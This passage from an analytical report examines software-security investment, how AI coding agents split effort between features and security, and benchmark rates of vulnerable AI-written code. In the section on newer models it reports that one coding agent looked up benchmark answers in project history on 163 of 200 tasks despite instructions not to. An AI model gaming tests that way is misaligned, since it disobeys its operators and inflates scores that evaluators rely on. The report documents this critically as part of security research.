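| 0 | 250 | 168 | 75 | 34 |

Under the accounting rule, the team lowers the density of flaws in new code while repairs reduce the stock of existing ones. Those repairs have to continue because flaws remain in code that nobody examines. The smooth curve is an approximation. Ozment and Schechter found that exponential models didn't fit OpenBSD's vulnerabilities.

A team can't switch to safe languages overnight, so Google's simulation assumes that the move takes ten years. It also assumes that the code base doubles every six years. In the simulation, vulnerabilities still drop sharply by the end, even though there is more unsafe code than at the beginning.

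Android's figures follow the same pattern. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, and Vander Stoep reports that they fell below 20% in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, to a projected 36 in 2024, despite a slight rise in 2023, so the lower share isn't just the result of other kinds of flaw increasing. Google says memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe than others and more likely to be exploited, so removing them should reduce risk more than removing the same number of other flaws. It also thinks its parallel work on the old code may have helped, so the decline may not be due entirely to the new languages.

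These figures again come from a company reporting on its own programme. Its very low estimate of flaw density in Rust is based on one flaw, found in the Rust code of CrabbyAVIF, which could have let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, places guard areas around large blocks. These made the flaw impossible to exploit, which shows that the older defences still matter. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked "unsafe", which lets programmers do things the language normally forbids.

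The switch to Rust did not require a pause in development. The shorter reviews and fewer withdrawn changes described earlier suggest that it now speeds development up, though it may not have at first. Rust's advantage in review time grew considerably between 2023 and 2024, which Google suspects is because its programmers had become more expert. The comparison also leaves out the work of training people and connecting Rust to existing C++. Even in 2025, Google's own programmers added only slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++ to Android.

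### Comparing the triggers

| | Microsoft, 2002 | OpenBSD | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attacks, then a decision by leadership | Developers' own priorities | Rising cost of flaws, and a suitable language |
| Known cost | $100 million or more | Not measured | Total not published |
| Effect on delivery | Two-month stop; contributed to a delay | Releases stayed regular | Faster reviews once programmers had experience |
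| Main result | Serious bulletins fell from 40 to 9 | Reports of original flaws fell from 58 to 28 | Memory-safety share fell from 76% to under 20% |
| Who counted | Microsoft | Outside researchers | Google |
| Did it last? | The priority faded | Yes, over two decades | Yes, so far |

None of these developers is known to have acted because customers had left. Gates feared that customers would leave, but worms and embarrassing flaws got the attention of Microsoft's managers. Lipner and Howard write that the 2002 pushes would have been much harder without active support from senior managers. A programme that depends on such support is vulnerable when managers become interested in something else, and the review board seems to have thought that roughly this had happened.

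Android's approach depends less on continued pressure from executives, because once a component is in Rust, the compiler checks each change to it. Microsoft had something similar in 2002 with .NET, which helped programmers avoid buffer overruns, a common memory error. But much of an operating system needs low-level control of the machine. Rust can provide that control, while Vander Stoep says languages such as Java are no substitute for it. For the existing Windows code, Microsoft had to combine training, scanning tools and a great deal of labour.

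Security work that takes less effort therefore seems more likely to last than work that managers have to keep defending against new features. Three cases are too few to establish this, and Android's programme is much younger than Microsoft's was when the board criticised it. The Android team also had a strong reason to use the new language, because it was already dealing with the flaws in the old ones. A developer that loses little when its software is attacked has less reason to use even an easy tool, and economic models of underinvestment in security start from this weak incentive.

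### Unusual developers

These developers are also a poor sample of the software industry. Microsoft could afford to halt the regular work of thousands of engineers for two months, and Google could retrain its programmers and build tools to connect two languages. OpenBSD had a reputation for security to protect, and researchers chose to study it because of that reputation. Companies are more likely to publish successes than failures, because a firm that spent a year on hardening and saw no improvement would have little reason to report it.

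Firefox is a partial check on this, because Shi and colleagues did not choose it for putting security first. Its vulnerability density also fell over time, though for most of its first nine years it was almost ten times OpenBSD's at the same age. Some of the gap may reflect Firefox's popularity, which gives people more reason to look for its flaws. Firefox is not typical either, because Mozilla pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities and has a large community of developers.

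Most software comes from developers who have less money and face less public scrutiny than the large platform companies, and these developers' choices limit how well the platforms can protect customers. Michael Stephenson, a product manager for Windows Server, said in 2003 that even if Microsoft built the most secure operating system in the world, customers who ran insecure applications on it would be no better off.

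## Where the gains from AI coding tools have gone so far

Using data from more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026, Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increase coding far more than releases. They could see where in the production process the gain shrinks, but not what the extra code was for. Evidence on how the gain is split between features and security has to come from studies of the pull requests that agents open and surveys of how developers use the time they save.

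### From lines of code to releases

The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022, suggests code as a programmer types. Supervised agents, which spread in early 2025, work while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents work alone and open a pull request when they finish.

Demirer and colleagues could not assign tools at random, so they used a matched event study. They paired each developer, at the date of first using a tool, with someone who had been similarly active at the same time a year earlier. They went back a year because many people who seem not to use AI may be using it privately, and comparing adopters with them would make the tools look less useful than they are. They then compared how much each person's weekly output had changed from their own earlier average.

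The table shows the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
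| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up effects estimated for different groups of developers, so it doesn't show how any one developer's output changed across all three generations. Each developer's percentage change also counts equally. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The least active developers gained the most, so total output probably rose by less than the table suggests.

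People may also adopt a new tool just as they enter a busy period. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis for Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% for supervised agents, so busy periods can't explain most of the AI effect.

The estimates for releases are less reliable. They include only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample. They also differ by tool. Supervised use of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, was associated with 29% more releases, but releases hardly changed with GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex.

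### Why the gain shrinks

In the researchers' model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The *elasticity of substitution* (different from the elasticity of demand used earlier) measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra review. At 1 or above, more code could keep raising output without limit, even with no extra review. The researchers' conclusion that AI is a poor substitute for human effort is based on an estimate of 0.25.

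Suppose a tool multiplies the output of one stage by *A* while human effort stays the same. With their estimates, the output of the next stage is multiplied by:

> (0.75 × *A*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25, and 0.75 is the estimated weight of the previous stage's output. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that, the formula predicts a multiplier of 1.54 for files, close to the measured 1.51. Applying it four more times predicts 1.09 for releases, compared with the measured 1.10. Even if the previous stage's output grew without limit, the next stage would produce only 59% more.

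The formula fits well partly because the researchers chose both numbers to match the autocomplete results, and they call the exercise suggestive. Supervised agents did better than the formula predicts for files, commits and pull requests, presumably because they help with those stages directly. The limit on output should therefore move as AI takes over more of the checking.

The number of releases also doesn't measure the amount of new code, because a release can contain ten changed lines or ten thousand. Demirer and colleagues counted lines on the main branches of projects, so much of the extra code had already been merged. The new code that enters the accounting rule may therefore have grown by much more than 30%.

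### More apps, but no more use

App store data show that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, and a long decline in new Android apps reversed. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

Total use of new apps did not rise with their number. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in the three stores with usage data. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or people have limited attention for new ones, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

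An app with no users exposes hardly anyone to security flaws, so counting new apps would exaggerate the added risk. But the study measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. It has no data on vulnerabilities and does not cover software that firms build for themselves or sell to other firms.

### Security work by agents

Several research groups have used a dataset called AIDev to study the tasks people give to coding agents. Its curated part has 33,596 pull requests that five agents opened in 2,807 popular GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the dataset covers an early stage of their use.

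In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and descriptions of AI agents' pull requests for words such as "vulnerability", "password" and "token". Two researchers read the 2,598 matches and kept the 1,293 whose main purpose was security, or 3.85% of all the agents' pull requests.

| Kind of security work | Pull requests | Share merged, of those closed |
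|---|---|---|
| Security features, such as login or access controls | 554 | 65% |
| Fixes for vulnerabilities | 506 | 54% |
| Security settings and compliance | 134 | 70% |
| Updates to outside components | 113 | 66% |

Fourteen pull requests fall into two categories. Fixes for vulnerabilities make up only 1.5% of everything the agents submitted. Some security features, such as a new way to log in, are also user features, so not all of the 1,293 count as hardening. Much of the work was indirect. Agents often restructured code, added tests or wrote documentation as part of a security change.

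The search could also miss security work that a description doesn't mention or that is a small part of a larger change. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 39.9% of a sample of agents' pull requests had several purposes, compared with 12.2% of people's. If an agent adds a payment form and checks its input properly, it has done some security work, but the data will probably show only the form.

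The average of 3.85% also hides a lot of variation. One project supplied 8,913 pull requests, over a quarter of the total. If none of those were security work, the share across the other projects would be 5.2%. By agent, the share ranged from 1.3% for Codex to 14.6% for Claude Code, although the Claude Code figure is based on just 67 security pull requests. Codex opened almost two-thirds of the pull requests in the sample, so the average mostly reflects how people used it.

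How much security work coding agents do seems to depend heavily on what people ask for. Of GitHub Copilot's security pull requests, 81% were linked to an existing issue (a task or problem someone had already written down). A low share of security pull requests from an agent may therefore mean that its users didn't ask for security work.

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined the same 33,596 pull requests and counted only 675 (2%) as security-related. They searched with a different list of words, which has many terms for attacks and program errors, such as "injection" and "crash", but lacks "authentication", "password" and "encryption", so it will miss much of the work on security features. The search found 1,047 matches. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then judged each match from its title and description and rejected about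 a third, whereas Siddiq and colleagues used human readers for this step. The right count depends on how much borderline security work one wants to include.

### How maintainers treated it

Project maintainers merged 61.5% of the agents' security pull requests that were no longer open, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. Rabbi and colleagues report a lower figure for security pull requests, 52.4%, because they include ones that were still open. Without those, their figure is 61.8%.

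Security pull requests also stayed open longer, for a median of 3.9 hours compared with less than seven minutes for the rest. Seven minutes leaves little time for a careful review, though the person who closed the pull request may sometimes have followed the agent's work beforehand.

Most of the difference in merge rates seems to come from the size of the changes. Three-quarters of the closed security pull requests had descriptions longer than 69 words, which Siddiq and colleagues used as a rough sign of a large change. Maintainers merged security work slightly more often than other work when the descriptions were shorter, but less often when they were longer (53% against 60%).

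Maintainers merged a larger share of people's security pull requests than of agents', but took longer to close them. In a set of projects where agents had also done security work, maintainers merged 79.2% of people's security pull requests, after a median of seven hours. Merging shows only that a maintainer accepted a change, and neither group of researchers established whether the merged changes made the programs safer.

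### Features, fixes and documentation

A comparison across all tasks suggests that agents do more feature work than people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared the AIDev pull requests with 6,618 that people made in roughly the same months.

| Purpose of pull request | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 42.8% | 28.5% |
| Fixes | 23.6% | 27.2% |

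After these, agents most often wrote documentation and tests, while people most often did routine maintenance and worked on build systems. The gap in features is large, but people may be handing new features to agents and keeping the awkward repairs for themselves, so the team as a whole could be doing as many repairs as before. *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, with a smaller sample, found almost no gap in maintenance and configuration, which made up 20.7% of agents' pull requests and 21.2% of people's.

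Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found a different ranking in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* They studied 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 Python projects, up to November 2025. An AI model summarised each pull request, and a program grouped the summaries by topic. Documentation was the most common topic, and dependency updates and testing were also near the top.

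This is consistent with the 42.8% for features, because the 24 topics spread new features over several headings, such as user interfaces, cloud services and new functions. Security has no category of its own either. Some of the dependency updates will have removed known vulnerabilities, but the paper does not report how many.

One of the rarest topics was "token management", a term that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues use in two ways. They define it as the handling of login tokens, keys and other credentials, but when they explain why it is rare, they discuss the tokens that AI companies charge for, which are units of text. It's therefore unclear whether the low number means that developers keep agents away from sensitive security work.

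### The missing baseline

A share of about 4% shows that AI has diverted effort from security only if the share would have been higher without AI. Even then, the total effort spent on security matters more than the share.

A hypothetical team merges 100 pull requests a year, 10 of them for security. It starts using agents, which add another 150, including 6 for security. Security's share of the team's pull requests falls from 10% to 6.4%, but the team now makes 16 security changes instead of 10. If reviewing the agents' features takes so much time that people complete only 3 security changes of their own, the total falls to 9, and the team really has moved effort away from security. Agents devote 4% of their pull requests to security in both cases.

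None of these papers has a baseline that could distinguish the two cases, though Siddiq and colleagues come closest. Of 4,306 pull requests by people, they confirmed 634 (14.7%) as security work. But these pull requests came from 198 projects selected because agents had done security work there, and such projects may need more security work than most. The paper doesn't give the corresponding share for agents in those projects.

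Combining two of the papers hints that people do proportionally more security work than agents. Pham and Ghaleb's 6,618 human pull requests seem to be the full set from which Siddiq and colleagues selected their 4,306. If so, security work makes up at least 9.6% of the full set, even if the remainder contains none. The agents' figure is 3.85%, but it comes from a different mix of projects, including the one that supplied over a quarter of their pull requests. The comparison also covers a period when both people and agents were at work, so it can't show what people did before agents arrived.

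AI agents may do few security updates partly because older bots already do them. These bots follow fixed rules and have long opened pull requests to replace outdated components. *Who Said CVE?* (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026) found that such bots made about 69% of all mentions of vulnerability identifiers, such as CVE numbers, in pull requests from AIDev projects.

*How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) is a plan by the same researchers for a fuller comparison. They intend to collect all the pull requests from the same projects and period, search them for security language as well as CVE numbers, and scan the code before and after each security-related change. This could provide a human baseline for the same projects, but the plan has no results yet. It also covers only months when agents were already active, so it would not provide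 a baseline from before AI.

### What developers say about saved time

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers. They estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Their examples included optional tools, such as dashboards, and tedious jobs, such as testing and documentation.

This looks like the rebound effect, but it also shows that the extra work doesn't have to be features for customers. The 27% figure doesn't separate security from other work, and Anthropic's staff are not typical, since they work for the company that makes the tool and know it unusually well.

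Atlassian, which sells software for managing programming projects, surveyed about 3,500 developers and managers for its 2025 report on developer experience. Developers said they used the time AI saved them to improve code quality as well as to build new features. This is some evidence that the gains don't all go to features. However, "code quality" can mean code that is tidier or easier to change, and such code can still have security flaws, such as letting one customer read another's records.

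Both companies sell AI products and benefit from reports that the products save time and that people use that time well. Developers may also prefer to say that they spent a free afternoon improving old code. Their estimates of the time saved can be wrong too. In a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), cited by Demirer and colleagues, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, but thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to be careful with self-reported savings.

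### Faster delivery and less stability

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys technology workers about how fast their teams deliver software and how stable that delivery is, meaning how often a change causes a failure or forces the team to do unplanned repairs. In its 2024 report, teams that used more AI delivered software slightly more slowly and with lower stability. In the 2025 report, based on nearly 5,000 responses, teams that used more AI delivered faster, but still with lower stability.

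The change in delivery speed fits the GitHub data, in which newer tools had larger effects. The lower stability suggests that testing and review have not kept up with the extra code, at least in some teams. If so, part of the gain is going into repairing the new code, and the people making these urgent repairs have less time to look for old vulnerabilities.

DORA's figures are also self-reported, and the association they show may not be causal, since teams under pressure to deliver may both adopt AI faster and break more things. Stability is also different from security. A release with a missing permission check can run for years without failing, and a security fix that causes an outage counts against stability. The results are a reason to worry about how carefully teams check their code, but they can't show whether that code has become easier to attack.

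### What private records could show

Public evidence only partly shows how the gains have been split between security and features. A larger share of agents' pull requests than of people's are for features, and between 2% and 5% of agents' pull requests are mainly about security, depending on how one defines that and how one treats the largest project. Developers report spending some of the time they save on quality. Nobody has measured how many hours a team spent on features and on hardening before and after it adopted AI.

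Public projects may not represent the rest of the industry. Demirer and colleagues checked GitHub's internal data for November 2025 and found that their public method identified only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent. The software that runs banks and hospitals is mostly private, and the firms that write it may assign quite different work to agents.

Those firms already have much of the information needed. Many label security tasks in their task trackers, so they could record how many they complete each month, how old the unfinished ones are and whether an agent or a person did the work. AI companies could publish the share of coding requests that concern security, by type of customer. To be useful, either kind of record would need to include totals as well as shares and start before the firm adopted agents.

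Staffing records matter too, because if a firm cuts a fifth of its programmers but releases as much software as before, the number of releases won't show whether it lost the people who fixed its existing code.

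## How often AI-written code is vulnerable

The accounting rule depends on how many vulnerabilities new code contains. For AI-written code, published rates range from about 3% of pull requests to well over half of the tasks in some tests. The tasks researchers set and the methods they used to find flaws explain more of this range than which model wrote the code.

### Early studies

The best-known early figure comes from Pearce and colleagues (2022), who tested GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, on 89 programming scenarios where security mattered. About 40% of its suggestions were vulnerable, according to *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026).

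A programmer can reject or repair a suggestion, so other researchers studied people working with an assistant. In a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote significantly more vulnerabilities than people without one, yet felt more confident about their code. Sandoval and colleagues also ran a user study, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) describes the two studies' conclusions as partly conflicting. Both studies used tools that are now several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to today's rate.

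### Veracode's test of models without tools

Veracode, which sells security testing, has tested more than 100 AI models. It gives each model the same coding tasks in several programming languages, without mentioning security, and checks the code for known types of vulnerability. According to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the average pass rate was 56%, almost the same as a year earlier, although nearly all the code is now free of syntax errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, at 68%. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for those that don't. Larger models and models built for coding did no better than others.

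These averages hide large differences between types of flaw, which Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) sets out.

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The program protects data with an unsafe algorithm | 87% |
| SQL injection | Text from a user becomes part of a database command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Text from one user runs as code in another user's browser | 15% |
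| Log injection | Text from a user creates false entries in the program's log | 12% |

Veracode suggests that models can learn some defences as repeatable patterns, but that others require following a user's input through the whole program. A model that sees only a small task may be unable to tell whether another part of the program has already made that input safe.

The overall pass rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks. The simple average of the four rows is 49%. In a hypothetical project where 70% of the risky work involves database queries and the other three types make up 10% each, the same models would pass 70% of the time.

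The 56% also can't be the average for the models in Veracode's size comparison, where large, medium and small models averaged 53%, 51% and 51%, so it presumably covers a different set. Veracode tested models on their own, without the tools an agent can use or a person to review the code. It recommends its own products as a remedy, so it benefits from a poor result, but tests led by university researchers have produced low scores too.

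### Tests that attack the program

The two main ways to check code for vulnerabilities automatically are *static analysis* and *exploit tests*. Static analysis compares the code with patterns of known flaws without running it. It produces false alarms and misses some real flaws. An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. A successful attack shows that the flaw is real, but a program that withstands the attack may still have other flaws, so *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) treats the test score as an upper limit on how secure the code is.

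BaxBench is a set of exploit tests for *backends*, the parts of web applications that run on a server. A model must write one of 28 backends from a description, using one of 14 programming frameworks. To succeed, the program must withstand attacks written by security experts. It must also do its job, because a program that does nothing would be hard to attack too.

The best model that von Arx and colleagues tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. It wrote working backends for 81% of the BaxBench tasks, and backends that were also secure for 60%. On AutoBaxBench, a successor with 40 new backends, 83% of its programs worked, but only 36% were working and secure.

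The new backends are larger on average, and the new attacks, written by GPT-5, are more thorough, so the lower score doesn't mean that the model's code had become worse. When the researchers had GPT-5 write new attacks for the original 28 backends, those attacks flagged more than twice as many programs as the experts' attacks had. The researchers checked all 71 of the new attacks by hand and found one that was unsound. Code can therefore look less secure just because the attacks have improved.

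The newest of these tests, the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), uses 150 vulnerabilities from real software. Each of its 450 tasks removes a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project around one of these flaws. An agent has to write the missing code from a description that never mentions security. Hidden tests then check that the code works and replay an attack on the original flaw.

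The six agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but only 16% to 25% of their solutions were both working and secure. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of working and secure solutions, but it succeeded at all three sizes for only 12% of the flaws.

An agent can be careful and still leave a flaw. For example, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a program that imports archives of files in YAML, a text format for data. It wrote 207 lines, tested them with 33 checks of its own and fixed a problem with damaged archives. The code passed all 14 hidden tests of its functions but failed all four security tests. Kimi K3 had used the default YAML reader, which creates whatever kinds of object an uploaded file specifies. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the reader's safe version and passed.

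The agents did best on memory errors, where 34% of attempts produced code that worked and was secure. That compares with 18% for access control, which decides who may do what, and under 1% for flaws that reveal information to the wrong person. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents include safeguards that are part of writing good code, such as checking the size of a piece of data, but rarely work out rules the description doesn't state.

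Some of these rules might be hard for anyone to guess. A human programmer unsure which customer details to hide could ask someone, but the agents couldn't. Wu and colleagues also preferred difficult cases. And each task is based on code that had a vulnerability, so the original code would score zero on security. The low scores show that agents often repeat people's mistakes, but not that they make more of them.

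### Asking for secure code

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with one extra sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Its share of working solutions barely changed, but the secure portion of those rose from about 28% to 53%. Two other agents gained around 16 points each, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one.

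This is a large improvement from a one-sentence reminder, and it suggests that many of the flaws don't come from a lack of knowledge. But more than half of even GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts still failed, and the reminder did little to reduce flaws that reveal information.

Blain and Noiseux found that adding security instructions had a much smaller effect in older models, reducing the share of vulnerable answers from 64.8% to 60.8%. Their test used different tasks, including many in which a C program calculates how much memory it needs, so the comparison doesn't prove that newer models respond better to such instructions.

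### Whether newer models write safer code

Veracode's average has hardly changed, but newer agents have improved on a test that Endor Labs, another security company, runs. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) describes the test, which has 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. In each task, an agent rewrites a feature that once had a vulnerability. The best result in April 2026 was working, secure code on 17.3% of tasks.

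*GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports that by September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 36.9% and GPT-6 Astra 34.1%. April's best result came from GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex tool. In the same tool, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.1%, 14 points below GPT-6 Astra. Some of Astra's gain came from writing more working code, but the share of working solutions that were secure also rose, from about 30% to 42%.

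Newer models do not always write safer code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested four Claude models on 26 prompts for code that is easy to get wrong. Static analysis found nothing wrong with 54% of the first drafts from Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4.6, at 35% compared with 47%.

Agents can also cheat on tests built from public projects. Compagna reports that one agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, looked up the answer in the project's history in 163 of 200 tasks, despite instructions not to. Endor Labs now removes confirmed cases from the scores, which would otherwise partly reflect how well agents find existing fixes.

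### Flaws that agents copy from nearby code

Most of these tests compare models. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* describes experiments that kept the task the same and changed only the surrounding code.

One experiment used 20 places in five C and C++ projects where the original code had a known memory-safety vulnerability. The researchers removed the code at each place and wrote a short description of what it should do. They prepared two versions of each project, one with the necessary safety checks in similar code elsewhere and one without them. Five agents tried each version five times. An attempt counted as secure if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old flaw no longer triggered it.

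The share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. The difference ranged from 25 to 49 points and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose results were secure 91% of the time when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. One of its tasks was to build a file path in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The agent's code checked the path's length first when a neighbouring file did, but omitted the check when the researchers had removed it from that file.

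The study tested only twenty places, too few for a precise estimate, and selected ones with similar code elsewhere in the project, where copying is easiest. It also had no version without similar code, so the 35-point gap combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones. But the agents performed the same tasks in both versions, so the surrounding code must have caused most of a gap this large.

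A second experiment, with 96 web-backend tasks, separated the harm caused by existing code from any help it gave. The agent wrote a new application either in a project with no other applications or in one with up to five finished applications that it didn't need for the task.

| Other applications in the project | Average change in working and secure results, compared with working alone | Range across three agents |
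|---|---|---|
| Insecure | −3.4 points | −2.1 to −4.5 |
| Secure | +4.4 points | +1.4 to +9.0 |

Each agent made 288 attempts in each condition, so 3.4 points is only about ten attempts. Chance could explain part of the change for any one agent, but all three agents' results moved in the same direction. The smaller effect makes sense, because an agent can write a new application without reading the neighbouring code, whereas in the C and C++ projects it had to fit its work into existing code. Insecure neighbouring code also made little difference when the new application couldn't have the same kind of flaw. The agents seem to copy examples relevant to the task rather than become careless in general.

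Instructions changed how much the agents copied in the C and C++ projects.

| Instruction to the agent | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings, across five agents |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful not to copy bugs, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

It is normal to ask an agent to follow a project's style, since consistent code is easier to maintain, but in a project with old flaws this also makes the agent more likely to repeat them. When given a general security reminder instead, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100% when the surrounding code was secure but only 68% when it was insecure. In the web tasks, a warning about existing bugs also reduced the benefit of secure surrounding code, apparently because the agents relied less on all the existing code rather than picking out the good examples.

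### Agents that recognise their own flaws

The researchers then asked three agents whether the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific vulnerability 69.9% of the time. Agents seldom mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of it in 11.8% of the cases where it had written the flaw and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

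When the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way, 76.5% of the answers cited similar code with the same weakness. An AI model's explanation of its own behaviour may not give the real cause, but these answers are consistent with the experiment.

Blain and Noiseux had found the same pattern in older models, which recognised 70 of 89 vulnerabilities (79%) in their own code. A team could therefore catch many flaws by having an agent review its own code before submitting it. Both studies tested only vulnerable code, so they don't measure how often the agents would raise false alarms about good code.

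In Surikov's tests, one model reviewed the code, and the model that wrote it then tried to fix it using the review and warnings from static analysis. The number of warnings fell by 57% on average across the four Claude models, but 18% of the repairs introduced at least one type of warning that the first draft didn't have.

### AI-written code in real projects

Field studies examine code that people wanted for their own projects, so the tasks are more realistic. But these studies usually rely on weaker methods of finding flaws, because nobody can write a separate attack for each of thousands of changes.

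Kraishan searched the AIDev pull requests, which date from December 2024 to July 2025, for eight kinds of *security smell* in the Python, JavaScript or TypeScript lines they added. A security smell is a pattern that often accompanies a vulnerability, such as a password written directly into the code. Kraishan found at least one in 2.9% of 7,708 pull requests from agents and 4.6% of 1,225 from people.

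Most of the difference came from two patterns. Passwords and keys written into the code appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. Commands that run text as code appeared in 0.2% of agents' and 0.8% of people's. These are worthwhile improvements, but a simple search can spot both kinds of mistake. A search of added lines can't detect a missing permission check. Agents did badly on access control in the tests by Wu and colleagues, so Kraishan's method could miss some of agents' most common flaws.

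Static analysis has a similar weakness. Blain and Noiseux used a mathematical solver to look for inputs that make AI-written code fail, then ran six common analysis tools on the code. The tools missed 88 of 90 flaws. Blain and Noiseux found the flaws with a product from the company they founded, and many of the proofs assume that an attacker can choose a number that the rest of a program might restrict. Still, a low count from static analysis isn't good evidence that code is secure.

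The human and agent pull requests in Kraishan's study may also have involved different work, since people may have kept login systems and other sensitive jobs for themselves. The human sample came from 810 projects, while the agents' came from a larger group. Maintainers had merged most of the pull requests, so the figures mostly describe code they had accepted.

The rate varied widely by agent, at 1.6% for Cursor, 2.5% for Codex and 9.5% for Claude Code. The Claude Code figure covers only 241 pull requests, which were much larger than the rest, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people. Per line, none of the agents differed much from people. As in the earlier AIDev figures, the agents' average mostly reflects Codex.

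Kraishan also counted how often someone reversed a merged change within 90 days. This happened to 6.1% of changes by Codex, 14.5% by the agent Devin and 11.5% by people. These figures measure general reliability better than security, because people reverse changes for many reasons and may not notice a vulnerability.

Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 files in public GitHub projects whose code was attributed to AI tools. According to Surikov, 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness. This doesn't contradict Kraishan's 2.9%, which is a share of pull requests rather than files. Without a matching figure for files written by people, we can't tell whether AI made the code worse.

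### Why the rates differ

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much depends on the test, because several research groups used the same model.

| Task for GPT-5.6 Sol | Did the prompt mention security? | Secure results |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite features in Python projects (Compagna) | Yes | 20.1% |
| Rebuild code around 150 real flaws (Wu and colleagues) | No | 24.7% |
| The same tasks | Yes | 46.2% |
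| Fill a gap in C or C++, insecure code nearby | No | 42% |
| Fill a gap in C or C++, secure code nearby | No | 91% |

The rows differ in how long the model may reason. The C and C++ tests are also easier to pass, because the code only has to compile and withstand one known input, whereas the other tests check in detail that it works. But the one model's results range from 20% to 91%, a much wider gap than that between the best and worst of the six agents Wu and colleagues compared.

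Veracode's 44% failure rate applies to tasks that Veracode chose because a programmer could easily introduce a vulnerability. Most programming, such as changing the colour of a button or sorting a list, gives a programmer few opportunities to do that, so the rate often surprises people who use AI code every day without obvious trouble.

Suppose a firm accepts 1,000 AI-written changes, and 50 of them involve the kind of work Veracode tests. If 44% of those 50 are vulnerable, that makes 22 changes, or 2.2% of the total. At another firm using the same model, 200 of 1,000 changes might involve such work, and 88 would be vulnerable, or 8.8%. The 44% also doesn't account for flaws a reviewer would catch or types of vulnerability the test doesn't cover.

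The most useful missing figure is how often people fail the same tasks. If experienced programmers also failed 44% of the tasks under the same conditions, AI would not have made the code less secure. None of these tests also gave its tasks to human programmers, and Kraishan's comparison covers only patterns that a simple search can find.

### From test scores to the stock of vulnerabilities

To use a test score in the accounting rule, one has to convert it into vulnerability density. If each failed task leaves one vulnerability, the conversion is:

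> Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines = risky tasks per 1,000 lines × share that fail × share of failures that review misses

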